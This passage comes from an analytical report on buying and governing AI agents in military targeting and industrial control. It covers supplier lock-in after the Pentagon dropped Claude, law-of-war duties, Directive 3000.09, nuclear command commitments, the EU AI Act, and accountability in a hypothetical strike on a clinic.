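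Claude was hard to remove because people had built other things around it. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said in March. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are not "plug and play". An agent's instructions, its tools and its users' habits all fit one model's strengths and weaknesses, so staff have to adjust them when they switch to another model.

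Michael now wants several models, partly because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. That arrangement is better only if each model can do the essential work. If three models each perform a different task, the Pentagon depends on all three suppliers.

### What a buyer must be able to replace

A buyer can lose a product without quarrelling with its supplier. Contractors that had no dispute with Anthropic still had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A supplier may also go bankrupt, raise its prices, withdraw an old model or come under a foreign government's export controls.

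The buyer should therefore compare how much notice it would get with how long a replacement would take. If a supplier can leave with 30 days' notice and replacing its model takes 220 days, as it did at the Pentagon, the buyer has to manage without the model for 190 days. It can negotiate longer notice, keep a tested substitute on the same network, or prepare a fallback mode that could last that long.

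| Part | What the buyer needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A second model, approved and installed on the same network | Move one essential function to it for a day |
| Hosting | The right and the computers to run a model without its developer | Disconnect the developer's service |
| Agents | Their instructions and tool settings, in a form other software can use | Rebuild one agent on another product |
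| Permissions and logs | Ownership, and a complete export | Read last month's log without the vendor's software |
| Platform | Documented data formats and interfaces, and a costed plan for leaving | Load one day's data into a competing product |
| Vendor's engineers | Staff of its own who can run the system | Work a shift without the vendor |

A substitute model stays ready only if people use it. If it handles, say, one task in twenty every week, staff will find out when an update breaks it. Running a second model costs money and adds another system to secure, so it makes sense for functions the organisation cannot suspend but is probably wasteful for tasks such as summarising meetings.

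Sankar argues that an institution should be able to choose a model for each use, change it, and hold its weights where necessary. An institution that has the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model on its own computers even if the developer refuses further service. This advice is sound, but the institution still needs a valid licence, suitable hardware and people who can maintain the model, and it will get no improvements from a developer that has withdrawn.

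Sankar's advice also suits Palantir, because a platform that works with every model makes the models replaceable but not the platform. The Pentagon's seven months covered changing the model while keeping Maven. Replacing Maven itself would almost certainly take longer, because its data feeds, permissions, applications and users would all have to move. A buyer should ask any platform vendor which customer last left, how long the move took, and what that customer had to leave behind.

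## Meeting the law and naming who answers

A state that contracts work out to a supplier keeps its duties under the law of armed conflict, and a plant owner that does the same keeps part of its liability. An AI agent has no legal duties and nobody can punish it, so a buyer has to know which rules apply to the people and organisations involved with the agent, and who among them would answer for a mistake.

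### Three rules for every attack

The fullest statement of these rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding custom.

The principle of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house has a military use must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023.

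Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two, so a commander who accepts planning software's ranking of options also accepts the weight it gives to civilian deaths.

Before an attack, the duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the law does not judge people by what they learned afterwards.

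A unified control layer may make this duty stricter. If software can search every connected database in a second, a commander can hardly argue that checking another source was impracticable. Time pressure is also a better excuse for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile than for commanders who chose to strike a thousand sites in a day.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

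These reviews suit equipment that stays the same. Lawyers who approve a bomb can assume that the next thousand will behave like the one they examined. But replacing the language model in targeting software can invalidate both the legal review and the test results.

Reviewers may also have little time. A September 2026 memo from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough for a familiar jammer, but it is short for software whose behaviour depends on data the lawyers have not seen. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which gives an unsure reviewer a reason to approve.

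### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. To that end, the directive requires testers to try the weapon against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off.

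The phrase "appropriate human judgment" does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. A commander could satisfy it by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording ambiguous when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The flexibility has a practical purpose, since shooting down missiles requires a different kind of judgement from bombing a building. But a vendor's promise of "appropriate human judgment" means very little unless the contract states who judges what, and when.

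Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding.

| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Required at both stages |
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Not required, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under the crew's supervision | Not required, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
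| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not required, and the directive may not apply at all |

The directive binds only the Defense Department. *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials declined to name the weapons they had reviewed, so outsiders also cannot easily check whether the department follows its own procedure.

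On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. That deadline has passed, and the department does not appear to have published an update, so a buyer should ask whether one is in force.

### Software that only recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A programme office can argue that this exclusion covers software that proposes buildings for attack, because the software has no warhead and launches nothing. But the software may have more influence than the missile over who dies, because the missile only flies to the coordinates it receives.

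CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, raised the same concern when he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He named systems that recommend targets, as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Changing the label would have less effect than it might seem. If an officer still chose each target, the software would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. But it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, clear controls and deactivation, which cover much of what a buyer would want.

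The best argument for the exclusion is that almost everything in a headquarters contributes to targeting, including maps and weather forecasts, and applying weapons rules to all of it would paralyse the staff. A narrower test could avoid this by exempting weather forecasts and covering only software that identifies a particular person or object to attack, or that removes candidates from a list before anyone sees them.

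Definitions matter more as the division of work between people and AI changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, but a change of settings could allow software that a department bought to give advice to initiate actions. Such a change is harder to notice if, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what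 "autonomous weapons" means.

The exclusion affects only what the department must do before it fields the software. The people who plan and decide on an attack still have to verify the target, whatever the software is called.

### American strategy and legislation

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 prioritizes speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary, describes an aim to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive non-statutory requirements, including some on testing. The board cannot waive the law of armed conflict, but it is unclear whether it could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is a policy rather than a statute.

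The strategy also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use", the term at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic, to its contracts for AI services. Where a contract includes this term, the supplier can no longer restrict uses that the law allows, so the limits on the system have the same gaps as the law.

The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. This protects commanders from a supplier who withdraws during an operation. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault may also need permission to correct it, so a contract should say who can give that permission, including at night.

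Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes an amendment on legal reviews and on notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. Such notices can help lawmakers see how often the department waives its own procedure, but they do not prevent it from doing so.

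Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further by restricting the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and launch nuclear weapons. Such proposals usually go through the annual defence authorisation act, but the 2027 bill was still stalled in the Senate in early November. A buyer should therefore treat both the bill and Slotkin's limits as proposals.

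### The UN talks of November 2026

On 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

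Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

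In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the largest military powers would probably stay out, as they did then.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Even if states agreed to all of this by 2028, a treaty might not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention.

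### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the one area where several major powers have made similar public commitments to human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable commitment.

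The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the American-Chinese statement. Suppose software merges satellite and radar data and produces a warning that 40 missiles are approaching. If the president then decides alone, the American-Chinese statement is satisfied. The 2022 promise would also require people to take part in producing the warning, at least if that step is critical. Neither commitment is a treaty, and other governments have no way to inspect the software.

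American policy has become less clear since then. Guidance issued under a 2024 memorandum prohibited using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded both the earlier memorandum and the guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it called for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. In the 2025 defence authorisation act, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

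The practical problem for a shared control layer is deciding where the nuclear part begins. An early-warning radar may serve both missile defence and nuclear decisions. If an agent can change how that radar's data reach the common operating picture, the agent may help inform a nuclear decision even though nobody connected it to a nuclear system.

### Plants and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if a company sells the same control layer to an army and a water utility, the Act can still apply to the utility's copy.

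The Act classes some AI as high-risk, including safety components used to manage and operate road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Chemical plants and car factories are not on this list, but AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, can be high-risk under a separate provision.

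At a water company, AI that detects a dangerous rise in pressure is a safety component. A scheduler that chooses the cheapest hours for pumping probably is not, but a regulator might decide differently if it could burst a main by starting too many pumps, because the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The owner has a better argument that the scheduler is not a safety component if they can show that independent equipment would prevent the burst.

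Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and allow effective human oversight. Operators will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. For critical infrastructure, the EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027. They will generally not apply to systems already on the market by then unless someone significantly changes the design. A buyer who signs in 2026 should therefore write the duties into the contract.

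Other laws still apply during the delay. Employers must protect their workers, and operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Courts can order an owner to compensate injured neighbours. Under new EU rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, software explicitly counts as a product, so an injured person may be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence. An owner who loses a batch or a month's production will usually have to rely on the contract for compensation, and suppliers commonly cap what they will pay.

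### A stale record and a true sensor report

Suppose a military database lists a building as a militia barracks because an analyst identified it as one four years ago. Two years later the building became a clinic. This morning a drone correctly reports two vans and a dozen people at the door. An AI agent merges the record and the report into one entry, "occupied barracks", with this morning's timestamp. An officer approves a strike after 90 seconds, and the strike kills 14 patients and staff.

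The drone's report was true but weak evidence. If 3% of records go out of date each year, about 11% of four-year-old records are wrong (1 − 0.97⁴). Vans and visitors are roughly as likely at a clinic as at a barracks, so seeing them leaves the chance that the record is wrong at about 11%. The agent treated the report as confirmation, and the new timestamp hid the record's age.

| Who | What an investigator could ask | Records needed |
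|---|---|---|
| Data owner | When did anyone last check the building? Did another office have a correction? | The entry's full history, with names, dates and unprocessed corrections |
| Supplier | Did the contract require the software to show each source's age? Had users reported similar errors? | The contract, fault reports, and the agent's model, version, instructions and memory |
| Tester | Did the trials include outdated records? Who accepted the remaining risk? | Test cases, results and the signed decision to field the system |
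| Officer | What did the screen show? Could the officer have waited or refused? | A copy of the screen, the evidence opened, and the time of each action |
| Commander | How many cases did each officer have? What followed earlier near misses? | Staffing, queue lengths, orders about pace and incident reports |
| State | Did it review the software, investigate the deaths and compensate the families? | The legal review, the investigation's findings and payments |

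Small changes in the facts change who has the most to answer for. If the screen clearly showed "last checked four years ago" and the officer had time to look further, the officer has the most to explain. If the contract required the software to display that date and it did not, the supplier does. If an analyst had recorded the clinic in a system that nobody had connected to the database, responsibility depends on who knew about the missing connection. If two officers had to clear 300 targets before dawn, the commander who set that pace has more to answer for than either officer.

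An investigator can separate these cases only if the records survive. The most important record is a copy of what the officer saw, because the database may have changed an hour later. Since September, Pentagon software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule doesn't cover targeting, but a similar record for each recommendation would let an investigator answer several of the questions in the table. The EU's minimum for civil operators, six months of storage, would be too short for a case like this, since the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike was still open after more than seven months.

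### Whether nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think such a case could leave nobody responsible. Drinkall traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the user can fully predict and control a machine that learns. A unified system adds a second difficulty, because many people contribute to each decision. In the clinic case, three parties made assumptions that might each seem reasonable alone: the data owner expected users to check the date, the supplier expected current data, and the officer expected the software to flag old records.

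The usual reply is that existing law covers such cases. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever person or program made the mistake, and owes reparation if the attack broke the law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable if they failed to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing.

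This reply is strong for reckless or deliberate attacks but weaker for honest mistakes. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and an agent cannot commit one. An officer who sincerely believed that the clinic was a barracks probably has not committed one either, because war crimes generally require intent or, on some readings, recklessness. If everyone took all feasible precautions, the state may not have broken the law either, even if fourteen civilians died.

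Suing the supplier may not help. Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the American government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

This gap existed before AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military blamed human errors and equipment failures, disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. AI can widen the gap by adding a step that nobody can fully explain, but a well-designed layer can also narrow it by recording far more than people remember after a night of combat.

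Evidence about performance can also change who is guilty. Suppose a commander learns from tests with planted false targets that officers approve a third of them, but keeps operations at the same pace. If a strike then hits a clinic, it is much harder to call it an honest mistake, because the commander knew the risk and accepted it. A command that never runs such tests avoids that knowledge, but has a weaker claim to have taken all feasible precautions.

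Armed forces can hold someone to account without proving a crime, by assigning a duty in advance and disciplining, retraining or removing a person who neglects it. For the clinic, one named person could have been responsible for rechecking records after two years, and another for limiting the number of cases per officer. A plant owner can do the same with set-point limits and alarm tests. Before accepting a system, a buyer can separately ask the data office, the supplier and the approving staff who checks the age of a record, because if each names one of the others, nobody is checking it.
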